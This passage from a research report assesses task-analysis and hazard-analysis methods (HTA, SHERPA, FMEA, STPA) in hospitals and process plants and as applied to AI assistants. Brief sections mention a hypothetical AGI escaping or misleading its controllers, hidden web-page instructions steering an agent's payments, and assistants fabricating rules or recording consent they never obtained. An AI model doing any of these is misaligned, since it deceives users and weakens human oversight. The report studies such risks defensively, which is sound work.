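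Furniss proposed improving this by having the nurse record that the drug had no prescription, which would make the system immediately prompt a doctor to review it. The nurses told him that the hospital could never adopt this. They were uncomfortable telling management about the existing practice because they expected managers to ban it more firmly. An analyst who interviewed only managers might therefore never hear of it, and nurses might avoid doing it in front of an observer.

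Furniss and colleagues found other departures from the rules in the 20-bed unit they studied. A second nurse was supposed to check each infusion before it started, but nurses sometimes checked afterwards, checked together instead of independently, or skipped the check. Nurses might also use a drip site in poor condition if delaying an urgent drug seemed worse. Some patients needed 10 to 20 infusions at once, more than their lines could carry, so nurses had to choose which drugs to delay.

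Most of these would count as errors under SHERPA's modes, but the nurses had reasons for all of them. For example, a nurse who leaves one patient to check another's infusion may be breaking a different rule, about staying with the first patient. Furniss and colleagues left SHERPA's modes out of their analysis because calling something a failure would prejudge whether it was harmful. They used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which maps the functions in a system and examines how variation in one affects the others.

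This objection applies more to working from written rules than to HTA itself. Annett tells analysts to observe the work and to ask what might happen as well as what should. A plan could easily include a branch for urgent cases when no doctor is free. But analysts may still leave variations they observe out of the tree. Lavelle and colleagues watched seven doctors and then agreed on one correct way to do a tracheostomy. This made sense for training, but the analysis would have left out any shortcuts they had seen.

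Deliberate departures from protocol may need separate study. *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting* (2008) used observations and interviews with 23 consultant anaesthetists to investigate why they intentionally depart from protocols. SHERPA can list a skipped check, but it has no error mode for one skipped on purpose, which a reminder is unlikely to prevent.

Written procedures can also leave out much of the work. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* compares a veterinary hospital's written process for giving infusions, which has seven tasks, with a FRAM model of the same process, which has 43 functions. Part of this difference comes from the model's finer detail. *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects*, which covers a project on blood-thinning drugs around surgery, gives clearer evidence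 of a gap. Researchers interviewed staff at two hospitals about what they actually did and learned that ward physicians were involved, although the original description of the process did not mention them. A tree based on that description would have left out every handoff to and from those physicians.

An AI assistant's policy and tool descriptions describe its work as imagined, and its traces record its work as done. But traces do not record what the people around the assistant do. If airline staff routinely waive a fee that the policy requires, an analyst has to learn this from the staff.

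### Checking the lists against later errors

Phipps and colleagues conclude that their work demonstrated the value of task analysis in improving anaesthetic practice. This is a strong claim for an analysis that produced suggestions for future work. Supporting it would require a record of later errors to compare with their list of errors, and measurements of harm with and without the suggested changes.

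Measuring harm would be very difficult for a procedure like tracheostomy, which kills between 0.16% and 0.25% of patients. If an improved procedure cut the death rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group, more than any single hospital could recruit, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Testing whether the list is complete would be much easier. If observers recorded 59 independent errors and found every one on the list, they could be 95% confident that the list covered at least 95% of the errors that occur. This would take about 24 procedures at the 2.5 errors per procedure that Lavelle and colleagues' ratings imply.

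Some researchers have combined task analysis with records of real errors, but not to test a list of errors predicted beforehand. Belbin (2015) paired a task analysis of anaesthesia with reports of critical incidents to find the stages at which errors occur and how serious they are. In *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*, a researcher reviewed recordings of every incorrect medication order and used HTA to trace where each error probably began. This is a good way to diagnose errors, but an analyst who has already seen the errors cannot show that the method would have predicted them.

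Work on emergency ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic suggests a way to predict errors before testing for them. *Human factors/ergonomics to support the design and testing of rapidly manufactured ventilators* (2020) describes how the team built task trees from the documentation for three existing models. Clinicians turned the trees into scenarios for usability tests, in which nurses and doctors had to assemble the breathing circuit, enter a patient's settings and change the alarm limits. If the analysts had also listed the errors they expected, the tests would have shown which ones they had missed. The developer of a booking assistant could list the expected failures, write a scenario for each branch of the task tree, and compare the failures in the traces with the list.

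## Industrial use in process control and the reliability of analysts

Researchers developed HTA for process plants. Chemical works, refineries and power stations still use it. Their operators work in some ways like an AI assistant. They read information from elsewhere, act through a control system, and often have to wait to find out whether the action worked. Some companies have applied the method to hundreds of tasks, so their experience also gives an idea of what it costs and how much the result depends on the analyst.

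### From training operators to preventing major accidents

In one of the earliest uses of HTA, K. D. Duncan, who devised the p × c stop rule with Annett, designed training courses for operators in petrochemical plants. Annett values Duncan's 1972 account because it thoroughly discusses how an analyst gets from a weak point in a task to a remedy, a step that HTA itself does not specify.

By the 1990s engineers were using the method for much more than training. Fewins, Mitchell and Williams used a version of it to assess operators' workload at a newly commissioned nuclear power station. They identified 56 critical tasks and dealt with the problems they found through interface design, staffing levels and automation. An AI assistant's developer can similarly make a tool's output clearer, add a human reviewer, or replace a step with ordinary code. Penington used a hierarchical analysis in a HAZOP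 study of oil-rig drilling. Annett's brief account of these projects gives no error counts, so it shows that engineers found HTA usable but not that it predicted the right failures.

The energy industry today uses HTA mainly in safety-critical task analysis. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on human factors safety critical task analysis* (2020) defines a safety-critical task as one where human factors could cause or contribute to a major accident, or fail to reduce its effects. A company first identifies these tasks and studies how people actually do them. It then breaks them down, often with HTA, and looks for errors using a list similar to SHERPA's. The list adds some error modes that SHERPA lacks, including misinterpreting information, having no plan and deliberately breaking a rule, all of which would be useful for analysing an AI assistant.

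Regulators encourage this work. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, lists safety-critical tasks among the topics its offshore inspectors may have to address. In Australia, NOPSEMA's *Critical task analysis* (2026) shows offshore companies an HTA of a crane inspection, then lists possible errors for the bottom-level steps, such as setting a torque wrench to the wrong value. The paper uses HTA as an example and lets companies choose their own method.

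### Mistakes that take hours to appear

Feedback in a process plant can be very slow. In Annett's example, an operator lowers the temperature of a vessel and learns how this changed the product only from a later laboratory test. Suppose a technician takes a sample every two hours and the test takes an hour. If the operator cools the vessel too far just after the noon sample, the first bad result arrives at 3 p.m., after almost three hours of spoiled product. In the meantime, the operator may see no effect and lower the temperature again. One action can also have several effects, which appear at different times and places and interact with other operations, so it may be hard to tell which adjustment caused the problem.

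An assistant that takes "an earlier flight" to mean earlier the same day has a similar problem. Its searches succeed, its prices are accurate and its offer is available, but all are for the wrong date. Discovering the error late can also increase the expected loss, p × c. If the misreading happens in 1% of conversations and costs £5 to correct at the next turn, the expected loss is 5 pence. If the traveller discovers it at the airport and needs a £400 ticket, the expected loss is £4. An analyst might reasonably leave this step as it is in the first case and split it further in the second.

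The plant has an advantage because it eventually receives the laboratory result. An assistant's trace may end with a satisfied customer, and the complaint may reach a different department a week later. To find these errors, a developer would have to link traces to later refunds and complaints.

The Energy Institute describes an analysis that dealt with slow feedback while a nuclear power station was still at the design stage. In the scenario, the reactor has shut down and the backup cooling supply is draining its storage tanks. The operator must eventually open valves to bring in water from the town's reservoir. The analyst divided the task into cues, decisions, actions, communications and feedback, and found problems such as these:

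| Part of the task | Possible failure | Reason | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal to start | Operator does not respond to falling tank levels | Monitoring lasts for hours alongside other work | Sound an alarm when 45 minutes' supply remains |
| Action | Operator does not open the valves in time | Valves are off-site, possibly in darkness or bad weather | Label the valves clearly and explain how to find them |
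| Signal to finish | Operator does not check that the right valves are open | The water lines have no flow meters | Display the valves' actual positions |

The last recommendation specifies actual positions because a display may show only where the control system has told a valve to go. According to the Energy Institute, this was a key contributor to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Reading the reservation back at step 7.1 serves the same purpose for the booking assistant. As an equivalent of the alarm, software should signal when a fare expires, so that the model doesn't have to keep track of the time if a traveller takes half an hour to decide.

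In another case, workers at a chemical site pumped organic peroxide out of 200-litre drums. They first had to fill each drum with nitrogen, because air could form an explosive mixture. An interlock stopped the pump from running until the nitrogen had flowed for long enough. But the analysis showed that a worker might leave the nitrogen hose unattached or attach it to the wrong drum. The nitrogen could then presumably flow for the full time without making the drum safe. The team could not devise a reliable way to detect either mistake. A booking tool has the same weakness if it can run once the assistant marks the customer as having agreed, because the assistant can do that without asking the customer.

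The guidance also warns against counting two checks by the same person as independent. Suppose a tank overflows only if an operator fails to check how much space is left in it and then fails to respond to an alarm, and each failure happens one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the tank overflows one time in 10,000. If an operator who misses the check also misses the alarm half the time, perhaps because they are tired, the tank overflows one time in 200. An assistant that reviews its own work using the same model and the same conversation history may well have this problem.

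### A count of errors at a fuel terminal

Mirzaei Aliabadi, Mohammadfam and Khorshidikia (2024), in *Human error identification and risk assessment in loading and unloading*, studied trucks carrying petrol and other fuels in Hamadan, Iran. They built task trees from observation, documents and interviews, then used SHERPA to predict errors.

| Type of error | Loading | Unloading |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 31 | 13 |
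| Checking | 4 | 1 |
| Communication | 2 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 0 | 0 |
| Selection | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 14 |
| No later step puts it right | 25 | 14 |

For the errors in the last row, the terminal relies on someone getting the step right the first time. For example, if a driver leaves the engine running during loading, no later step catches the mistake before it can cause an explosion.

The division by type is harder to interpret. Workers have to read the bill of lading, the document that specifies the cargo, several times, so the absence of retrieval errors from the analysis is surprising. The way the analysts classified the steps may explain it. They recorded an incomplete check of the bill as an action error at one step and a checking error at another. They also classed setting the fuel meter too high as "too much" of an action, although the worker might have misread the volume on the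 bill. The classification affects the remedy. Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues suggest attention to rest periods for the meter error, whereas a misreading might call for sending the volume to the meter electronically.

The error tables also don't match the published task tree. They leave out opening the tank lid and pumping the fuel, and number the later steps differently. The tables list step 3.12 as the recovery step for a meter set too low, but that number refers to measuring the fuel level in the tables and pumping the fuel in the tree. It is unclear from the paper whether the analysts considered pumping errors and found none credible, or never examined that step.

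Five experts rated the probability and severity of each error. Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues gave more weight to experts who were older, more senior, more educated or more experienced, so the chief engineer's opinion counted for almost as much as those of the two operators combined (0.285 compared with 0.305). Software turned the ratings into risk scores. For unloading, forgetting to disconnect the truck's earthing cable scored highest, with a broken earth connection as its listed consequence. Leaving the engine running scored lowest, although its listed consequence is a possible explosion. This ranking could be right if drivers hardly ever leave the engine on, but a manager should ask whether that is the case before relying on it. The software calculates scores to two decimal places, but that precision does not make the experts' ratings more accurate.

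Staff training is at least part of the remedy for 18 of the 37 loading errors. For an AI assistant, the equivalent of more training would be another sentence in the prompt. The Energy Institute advises companies to ask first whether they can remove the hazard, automate the human's part or add a barrier. It considers training unlikely to do much about slips and lapses. UKOPA's *Safety Critical Task Analysis* (2025), written for British pipeline operators, starts with the same questions.

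### What the work costs

The Energy Institute estimates that an analysis takes a few days if the task is complicated or the company has not done one before. Experienced analysts need about half a day for a simpler task if much of the preparation, including the task tree, is already complete. That is close to the three and a half hours estimated for checking the booking assistant's 103 candidate failures.

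Large sites have too many tasks to analyse them all. One company with 60 process units started with a list of 14,000 tasks and cut it to 1,400. At half a day per task, one analyst would need about 30 years for the full list and about three for the shorter one. Workshops with five participants would take five times as many working hours. A small site that stored and distributed liquefied petroleum gas identified only 12 safety-critical tasks, which would take one analyst about a week at the same rate.

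Cutting the list requires judgement. An operator of North Sea platforms scored about 80 procedures per platform and chose roughly ten for detailed analysis, but it could not rely on the scores alone. Starting a compressor scored highly even though staff considered it well understood and mostly automatic, while some rarer tasks went forward with lower scores. If analysts drop a task at this stage, it never gets an error table, however careful their later work is.

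Companies also save time by not trying every error mode on every step. The Energy Institute considers the full check too expensive in most cases. A workshop leader usually picks a subset of the modes, or shows the list at the start and then lets experienced workers think of how the task could go wrong. The Institute also encourages some free brainstorming to find unusual failures. This is sensible, but SHERPA's main claim to being systematic is that analysts try every mode on every step.

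Teams may not have time to finish even a modest programme of analyses. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports a six-month trial of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in hospital care for children and adolescents. In FMEA, a team maps a process and lists how each step could fail. Staff proposed 19 topics but completed only eight analyses, and they dropped seven topics because participants lacked time. Seven of the completed analyses concerned new or recently changed processes.

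A developer would probably also do most of this work after a change, such as a new model. The Energy Institute says the main reason to repeat an analysis is a change of plant, product, procedure or workforce. If an assistant had 12 important jobs and its developer spent half a day reviewing each one after each of four yearly model updates, the reviews would take 24 days a year. The task tree could often stay the same. A British refinery likewise planned to transfer findings between similar production units but still review each unit for local differences such as lighting and access.

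### How much depends on the analyst

The Energy Institute describes HTA as "relatively easy to learn and to use". Annett concludes from several studies that it is "far from simple", and the evidence mostly supports him.

Ainsworth and Marshall surveyed 30 task analyses in the defence industry in 1998. As Annett reports, half gave no stop rule and a third did not use diagrams. Only a minority reported their recommendations and how the analysis led to them. Without a stop rule, a reader cannot tell whether a branch ends because the risk is low or because the analyst ran out of time. Ainsworth and Marshall thought the most insightful analyses came from people with the most human-factors experience.

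In 2000, Patrick, Gregov and Halliday taught a small group of students the main features of HTA and asked them to analyse painting a door or making a cup of tea. The students' analyses were poor, especially the hierarchies. Most people know how to make tea, so the difficulty must have been in the method. With more training, similar students produced better analyses, though these still had problems. The participants in the vending-machine and cockpit experiments avoided this difficulty because they received a finished tree.

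HTA also took the longest of 11 methods in another experiment that Annett describes. Nine engineering students received up to four hours of training and practice in the methods, then used each to evaluate a car radio and cassette player. The students preferred observation and interviews. In a separate survey with few respondents, professional ergonomists considered HTA useful but thought it needed more training and practice than most methods.

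The Energy Institute's claim is easier to defend when the task is simple and an experienced person leads the work. But the Institute also describes the right level of detail in its guidance as a subjective judgement that depends on the analyst's experience. Two competent analysts could therefore produce trees of very different sizes for the same assistant, and so identify different numbers of candidate failures.

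The analyst also depends on what experts can explain about their own work. Annett recalls a case in which skilled operators were not sure how they made an important decision. Researchers blocked different sources of information and found that an operator was unconsciously listening to the machinery rather than looking at the product. A developer can test an assistant similarly, by removing a piece of information from its context and running the conversation again. This is likely to be more reliable than asking the model why it chose a particular flight.

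Some of the closest evidence on whether people agree about possible failures comes from FMEA in hospitals. Team members score each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that a facilitator at a British radiotherapy centre listed 34 possible failures and asked staff to score them separately. For 17 of the 34, the scores on at least one scale differed by more than five points. When the staff met to agree on scores, they removed two failures from the list and added four. A single analyst's list would therefore have differed noticeably from the team's, even though everyone worked at the same centre.

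Even when analysts agree on the scores, multiplying them can rank a less severe failure above a more severe one. The team's multiplied scores came to 400 (5 × 8 × 10) for coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily and 360 (9 × 4 × 10) for overriding a failed radiation-dose check. The order reversed when the researchers ranked failures by severity first. A developer who ranks an AI assistant's failures by multiplying scores could likewise fix a frequent nuisance before a rare but serious error.

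*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) notes that earlier research had found low reliability in some of these methods. The study compared the results of FMEA and a "what if" method at a clinic for patients taking blood-thinning drugs, and compared both with risks identified after the event. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), two hospital teams each analysed the use of two antibiotics. The researchers then compared the teams' process maps with observed work and their lists of failures with the hospital's incident reports.

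Shebl and colleagues' design would suit an AI assistant well. Two teams could independently build task trees for the same assistant and list its likely failures, and a third group could compare both lists with failures in the traces. If the teams agreed closely but both missed common failures, the method would be at fault. If each team found many failures that the other missed, the developer would need to pay for several analysts.

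### Fixes that are rarely tested

The seventh step of hierarchical task analysis is to test the remedies. Annett calls this the ultimate test of an analysis, but admits that the results are "rarely, if ever, reported". The Energy Institute's guidance, published 17 years later, gives little sign that this has changed. In its accounts of the peroxide drums and the nuclear cooling water, the entry for implementing and monitoring the safeguards reads "Not covered in reference source". The guidance's foreword credits the first edition with reported improvements in safety and reductions in losses, but gives no figures.

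In the absence of direct evidence, Annett suggests that HTA's continued use over 30 years may be the best sign of its value. The work costs companies money, and some have worked to make it routine. BP, for example, developed a version in which operators walk through a task on site and discuss where mistakes could happen. It seems unlikely that so many engineers would keep using a method if they learned nothing from it.

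However, a company may use a method because regulators expect it. The Energy Institute advertises that its process helps to satisfy regulatory requirements, and the reports on the nuclear station went to the licensing authorities to give them confidence in the design. Annett's own history also weakens the argument from long use, because industry had used time-and-motion study for half a century when researchers developed HTA to overcome its shortcomings.

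Major accidents are also too rare for a company to tell from its own accident record whether the analysis is working. Suppose 100 sites each have one major accident every 1,000 years, and better analysis halves the rate. Over 20 years the sites would expect one accident instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The long use of HTA is therefore better evidence that people find it practical than that it prevents accidents.

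Developers of AI assistants can test their remedies much more easily, because many of the failures are common. If an assistant fails to submit 2% of flight changes and a remedy cuts this to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 flight changes with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. A developer could simulate that many conversations without putting any traveller at risk, although simulated customers may not behave like real ones.

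## Published attempts to analyse AI assistants this way

No published study appears to have built a task tree for a conversational assistant, predicted its failures and compared the predictions with the assistant's traces. Some researchers and consultants have extended HTA or SHERPA to work that people share with AI. Others have applied related hazard analyses to AI systems, and a few have had language models do the analysis. Most of this work is proposals with an invented or partial example, so it is mainly useful for the error modes it adds and its ways of recording who does what.

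### Dividing the steps between people and AI

Dominic Furniss of Human Reliability Associates proposes extending SHERPA to any workplace that introduces AI. The analyst builds a tree of the work as people do it now, then a second tree that assigns each step to a person or to the AI. In Furniss's example, an operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. With AI, these three steps become seven. The AI monitors the reading, alerts the operator and later moves the valve. The operator reviews the AI's recommendation, confirms or overrides it, and monitors the result. The supervisor reviews the AI's log and approves.

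The AI now takes the reading and moves the valve, but people have four steps instead of three, all of them supervision. A description of the AI alone would not show this. Furniss gives no plan for either list, so it is unclear whether the supervisor approves the change before or after the valve moves.

Furniss adds three groups of failures. The AI can fabricate information, miscalculate or misidentify something. People can rely on it too much, stop monitoring it properly, misunderstand what it is doing, or fail to take over when it breaks down. The design may be too inflexible or too opaque. Furniss had heard of an AI system that searched incident reports for patterns and returned hundreds of "glass-related" incidents whose reports only mentioned equipment with glass parts.

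Fabrication deserves its own error mode, because an assistant can invent a fare rule without looking anything up. One remedy is for software to check that any rule the assistant quotes appears in the policy. Other entries on Furniss's list would not work as error modes. Biased training data is a cause of errors, and the loss of human skills happens over months, so neither describes how a particular step goes wrong. An analyst would have to sort the list before applying it to each step. The article is a consultancy's proposal for a service it sells, and Furniss drafted it with Anthropic's Claude. It does not compare the added modes with real failures.

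A tree that divides the work between people and AI may also go out of date. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, discuss methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at a task. They point out that an AI system that keeps learning will soon behave differently from the one the analyst studied. The person's role can change too, even if nobody redesigns it. As operators come to trust the system, they check it less and react more slowly, until they have in effect left the decision to the AI. The tree would still show "operator confirms or overrides", so an analyst would need to check periodically how often operators override the system.

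### A framework for aviation assistants

The SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) gives much fuller instructions. The EU-funded project aims to help aviation companies design assistants without human-factors specialists. These assistants give pilots and air traffic controllers predictions and advice, and are not conversational.

The designers first draw an HTA of the current work, with a colour for each person or machine. They then edit the tree to include the assistant and record which other steps each new step affects. Finally, they classify each bottom-level step as acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, or acting. Each type has its own questions to work through, which are the same whether a person or a machine does the step. One question for acquiring information is whether someone could treat faulty or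 outdated information as true.

In the worked example, an assistant warns pilots that their approach to the runway is becoming unstable, which may mean they have to perform a go-around (abandon the landing and try again). These are four of the seven steps in the published risk table:

| Step | Risks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Collect approach data | None listed | None listed |
| 1.2 Predict an unstable approach | False warning causes an unnecessary go-around; missed warning makes a dangerous approach seem safe | "To be decided" |
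| 3.1.1.2 Monitor aircraft speed | Pilot becomes complacent; strict limits cause nuisance alerts and unnecessary go-arounds | Recurring training; appropriate alert limits |
| 5.2.1 Announce plan to the other pilot | Pilot becomes complacent; communication is unclear | Training; standard terminology |

The third row shows the benefit of recording how steps affect one another. Pilots monitored the speed before they had the assistant, but they may do it less carefully once the assistant monitors it too. Someone who analysed only the new software could easily miss this.

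The table is weakest on the assistant's own steps. It lists no risks for collecting data, although the framework includes questions about incomplete and outdated data, and it lists no response to wrong predictions. For the pilots' steps, it relies heavily on training, which the Energy Institute considers unlikely to help much with lapses.

The SafeTeam Consortium developed the framework alongside two projects, the approach assistant and an assistant for air traffic controllers, and revised it after seeing how the project teams used it. This is some evidence that engineers can follow the instructions. The consortium acknowledges that the final version is "still untested", and it did not compare the risks with failures of either assistant. It hopes to achieve 80% of the results for 20% of the cost, based on a general rule of thumb rather than a measurement.

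### Using the tree as a blueprint

A task tree can also help developers build an assistant. *Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction* (Wingren, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) describes work on a robot that will advise pharmacy customers on emergency contraceptive pills. Privacy made it difficult to film real customers, so the team recorded two pharmacists in a laboratory, each serving three people who played customers. One researcher built an HTA from the recordings, and a pharmacist on the team helped refine it.

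The developers turned the goals in the tree into states in the robot's software. For example, the robot greets the customer, then moves to the state for identifying what they need. They also used the tree to find the points where a pharmacist should take over. This is a good use of HTA because developers can plan a handoff before coding it. A state-based program also makes it easy to match a failure to a step in the tree. With a language model that chooses its own next action, somebody would have to work out from the trace which step it was attempting.

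Wingren and colleagues did not list errors or test the tree against the robot's failures. Six role-played purchases are also too few to reveal most of the unusual requests a pharmacy receives. They found that HTA became cumbersome when several actors worked in parallel and each depended on what the others had done. They expect the problem to be worse for a robot that has to coordinate several AI models. This seriously limits HTA's use for assistants made up of several agents.

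### Examining the points of contact

Another approach analyses only the points where people and AI exchange something. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, draw the person and the machine as two parallel loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Every arrow from one loop to the other, which this report calls a handoff, is a place to look for failures.

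For each handoff, the analyst asks whether the person uses the AI's output as the designer intended, or misuses, abuses or ignores it. The analyst also asks about the output's accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness, then traces the causes and effects of each failure.

The paper's example is a fictional aid for air traffic controllers, described in the abstract as an assistant for a command-and-control system. It recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. The published table lists three failures, all at the point where the controller sees the recommendation: it keeps changing, the controller cannot understand it, or understanding it takes too long. After enough of these failures, the controller may start ignoring the aid or following it blindly.

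The questions about variability and stability cover problems that SHERPA leaves out, because its modes describe what goes wrong when someone performs a step once. An assistant may give different answers to the same question, or change its answer because the customer rephrased it. Testing each step once would often miss this. If a step fails in 5% of runs, 20 runs have a 64% chance of revealing the failure (1 − 0.95²⁰).

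Larwood and colleagues based the scenario on a real incident in 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a busy controller missed a chance to land it sooner. The incident shows why a controller might want help, but they present no evidence on whether the aid's predicted failures are realistic.

McLean, King and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, applied the broken-links approach to a far more powerful system. They imagined MILTON, an artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) that manages the roads of an Australian state in about 2050. They based their networks on a model of MILTON's purposes and functions and an existing model of how organisations control Australia's roads, rather than on an HTA. The networks contained five main tasks, 33 agents and 41 kinds of information.

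Breaking the links produced 363 risks, 141 between tasks and 222 between agents. Most concerned ordinary problems, such as drivers not receiving information about road conditions. In 21 cases, MILTON might escape human control, for example because its controllers did not know what it was planning. These risks are more precise than a general warning about loss of control because each involves specific information that someone failed to receive.

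The analysis covers less of the system than the number of risks suggests. The published figures give 546 links among the 33 agents, but McLean and colleagues examined only those to and from MILTON. MILTON's scores imply about 31 such links, or 6% of the total. The analysis therefore left out, for example, a breakdown between the police and the emergency services. As in the naval study, a broken link represents a missing message rather than a false one. Leaving out false messages matters more here because MILTON might deliberately mislead its controllers.

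McLean and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the research team reviewed the risks, and that no such system existed to test them against.

### Starting from losses or components

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) outlines its four steps. The analyst defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, maps who or what controls each part of the system, identifies control actions that could be unsafe, and works out how those actions might occur.

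HTA starts from the goal someone wants to achieve, while STPA starts from what must not happen. HTA is therefore more likely to reveal a harmless failure to book a flight, and STPA is more likely to reveal a successful booking that harms somebody.

An STPA analyst studying the booking assistant might consider when submitting a flight change would be unsafe, such as without the traveller's consent or after the quoted fare had expired. It could also be unsafe to withhold the change once the traveller had agreed to it and given up their old plans. SHERPA could find all three cases, but the analyst would have to combine entries from several steps.

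*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find the hazards of an agent's tools, then enforcing limits on where information can go. An agent usually adds each tool's output to the language model's context, so hidden instructions in a web page can affect a later payment. With the proposed controls, software could label the page's text and prevent it from determining who receives the money. The paper presents this as a vision for future agents. Yu and colleagues' test of a payment rule in a simulated bank is some evidence that such limits can work.

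Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the hospital teams used, can start from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. An analyst can use HTA to identify the steps and then apply FMEA to them.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI. For each failure, the analyst records the cause, a signal that would reveal it and a control that would prevent it or limit the damage. Sources of failure include data, models, tools, human organisation and attackers. Agents can also fail in planning and action, and groups of agents can fail in communication.

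The signal is a useful addition to SHERPA's table, which records whether a later step could correct an error but not how the developer would find out about it. For example, if the airline's booking system changed the format of its replies, which is one of the tool failures in the adapted FMEA, the assistant might misread every price from then on. A sudden increase in unreadable or missing prices would be a signal, and software that rejects replies in an unexpected format would be a control, neither of which depends on the assistant detecting its own mistake.

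### Language models as analysts

Checking every candidate failure by hand takes hours, so analysts may want to give the job to a language model. The best evidence on whether this works comes from human reliability analysis for nuclear power stations, a field that uses task analysis as one step towards estimating the probability of an error.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *KRAIL*, used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help find the error rate for a task. Four AI agents describe the task, its context, the mental work involved and the time limits. The model then suggests five attributes, such as the type of mental failure and the factor that made an error more likely. An expert accepts or corrects the suggestions, and software looks up the matching error rate in data from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

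The table shows how often the model identified the right factor, with and without five worked examples in its prompt.

| Type of factor | Cases in dataset | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of the situation | 59 | 62.8% | 77.7% |
| Availability and reliability of information | 11 | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Complexity of the task | 26 | 74.2% | 72.0% |

These figures are generous because an answer counts as correct if it appears anywhere among the model's five best suggestions. Finding the right error rate also requires getting all five attributes right. For familiarity, the attributes' accuracies with five examples range from 66.6% to 94.6%. If the errors were independent, all five would be right only about 38% of the time.

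The samples may also be smaller than the dataset. An accuracy of 62.8% on 59 cases should have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, but Xiao and colleagues report 12, which would fit a sample of fewer than 20 cases. The test cases come from the same official data that the model receives in its prompt. The experiment therefore tests whether the model can match a case to a known entry, which is much easier than predicting an error nobody has recorded.

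Choosing the wrong entry can have a large effect. In one pair of entries, the probability that operators dismiss critical information is 0.0016 if they have no misleading expectations and 0.25 if they do, about 156 times as high. If a failure cost £400, the expected loss would be 64 pence in the first case and £100 in the second. Under the £1 limit from the booking example, an analyst would stop splitting the step in the first case and continue in the second.

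Xiao and colleagues also ran the system without the four agents, which could have shown whether breaking down the task improved the answers, but their explanation of the results contradicts itself on which changes count as improvements. They do show that the system took about 100 seconds per case, much less time than a PhD student took to do the same classification by hand.

In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent two accidents in which a tube bursts in a nuclear plant's steam generator, then to analyse them with IDHEAS-ECA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method. Two of the method's developers reviewed the analysis.

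The model's output showed a lot of knowledge about nuclear power. Its accident scenarios developed realistically, and it identified the important operator actions. But it skipped the task analysis that the method requires before looking for errors. It listed six human failures where the reviewers' comments imply about three, because cooling the reactor, reducing its pressure and two later actions should be grouped together. It used terms from other methods, and described failures as "dominant" before anyone had calculated a probability.

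For HTA, the skipped step is the most worrying of these faults. A model that goes straight to a list of errors may produce plausible entries, but nobody can tell which steps it considered. The instructions may have been part of the problem, since Hildebrandt and Arigi do not mention giving the model the method's manual. The study also covers only one analysis by one model and includes no accuracy score. Both Claude models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones would probably do better.

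A sequel, *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026), proposes much tighter control. The model completes one step of the method at a time, in a fixed format and from approved sources. It must mark any claim without a source as unsupported, and it cannot continue until the missing evidence is supplied or a person accepts the gap. Someone using a model to build the booking assistant's tree could likewise require it to cite a line of the airline's policy or a tool description for every step.

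Hildebrandt also suggests testing the model with deliberately incomplete material. If the analyst leaves out the procedure the model needs, the model should report that the procedure is missing. If it describes the operators' actions anyway, it has invented them. This test would be easy to run on a model that builds task trees, but Hildebrandt reports no results.

A complete table can still be wrong. As Hildebrandt points out, software can check that every entry cites some evidence, but not that the evidence is good enough. A second model's review may not help much if both models tend to miss the same errors.

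*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents an AI tool for STPA and applies STPA to the tool itself. The analysis covers the language model, the software that checks its output, a voting system, the final approval before export and the engineer on call. From the hazards, the paper derives 21 principles for the tool's analyses and 8 for the system around it, and links each to the code that enforces it.

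When one language model analyses an assistant that runs on another, there is a particular risk that it will miss errors both models tend to make. If both learned real airlines' 24-hour rule in training, the analyst model might not list the assistant's misuse of that rule as a possible error.

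## Failures recorded in running AI agents and whether a task tree would list them

Researchers have collected thousands of traces of failed AI agents and sorted the failures into types. They did not first predict the failures from a task tree, so their work cannot show whether an analyst would have foreseen them. An analyst can still check whether each type fits a cell in an error table. Placing failures in hindsight is much easier than predicting them, so a good fit proves little, but a failure that fits no cell is a definite gap in the method.

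### Tracing failures to a step

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, came closest to using a task tree. They split each task into subtasks and recorded which depend on which, a technique adapted from automated planning. For example, a request to move tomorrow's flight to the cheapest option becomes four subtasks: retrieve the traveller's profile, retrieve their reservations, find the cheapest flight and change the reservation. They then split the last subtask into judging whether the rules allow the change and making it, because the two can fail for different reasons. The booking assistant's tree also puts these two steps in separate goals, 3 and 6.

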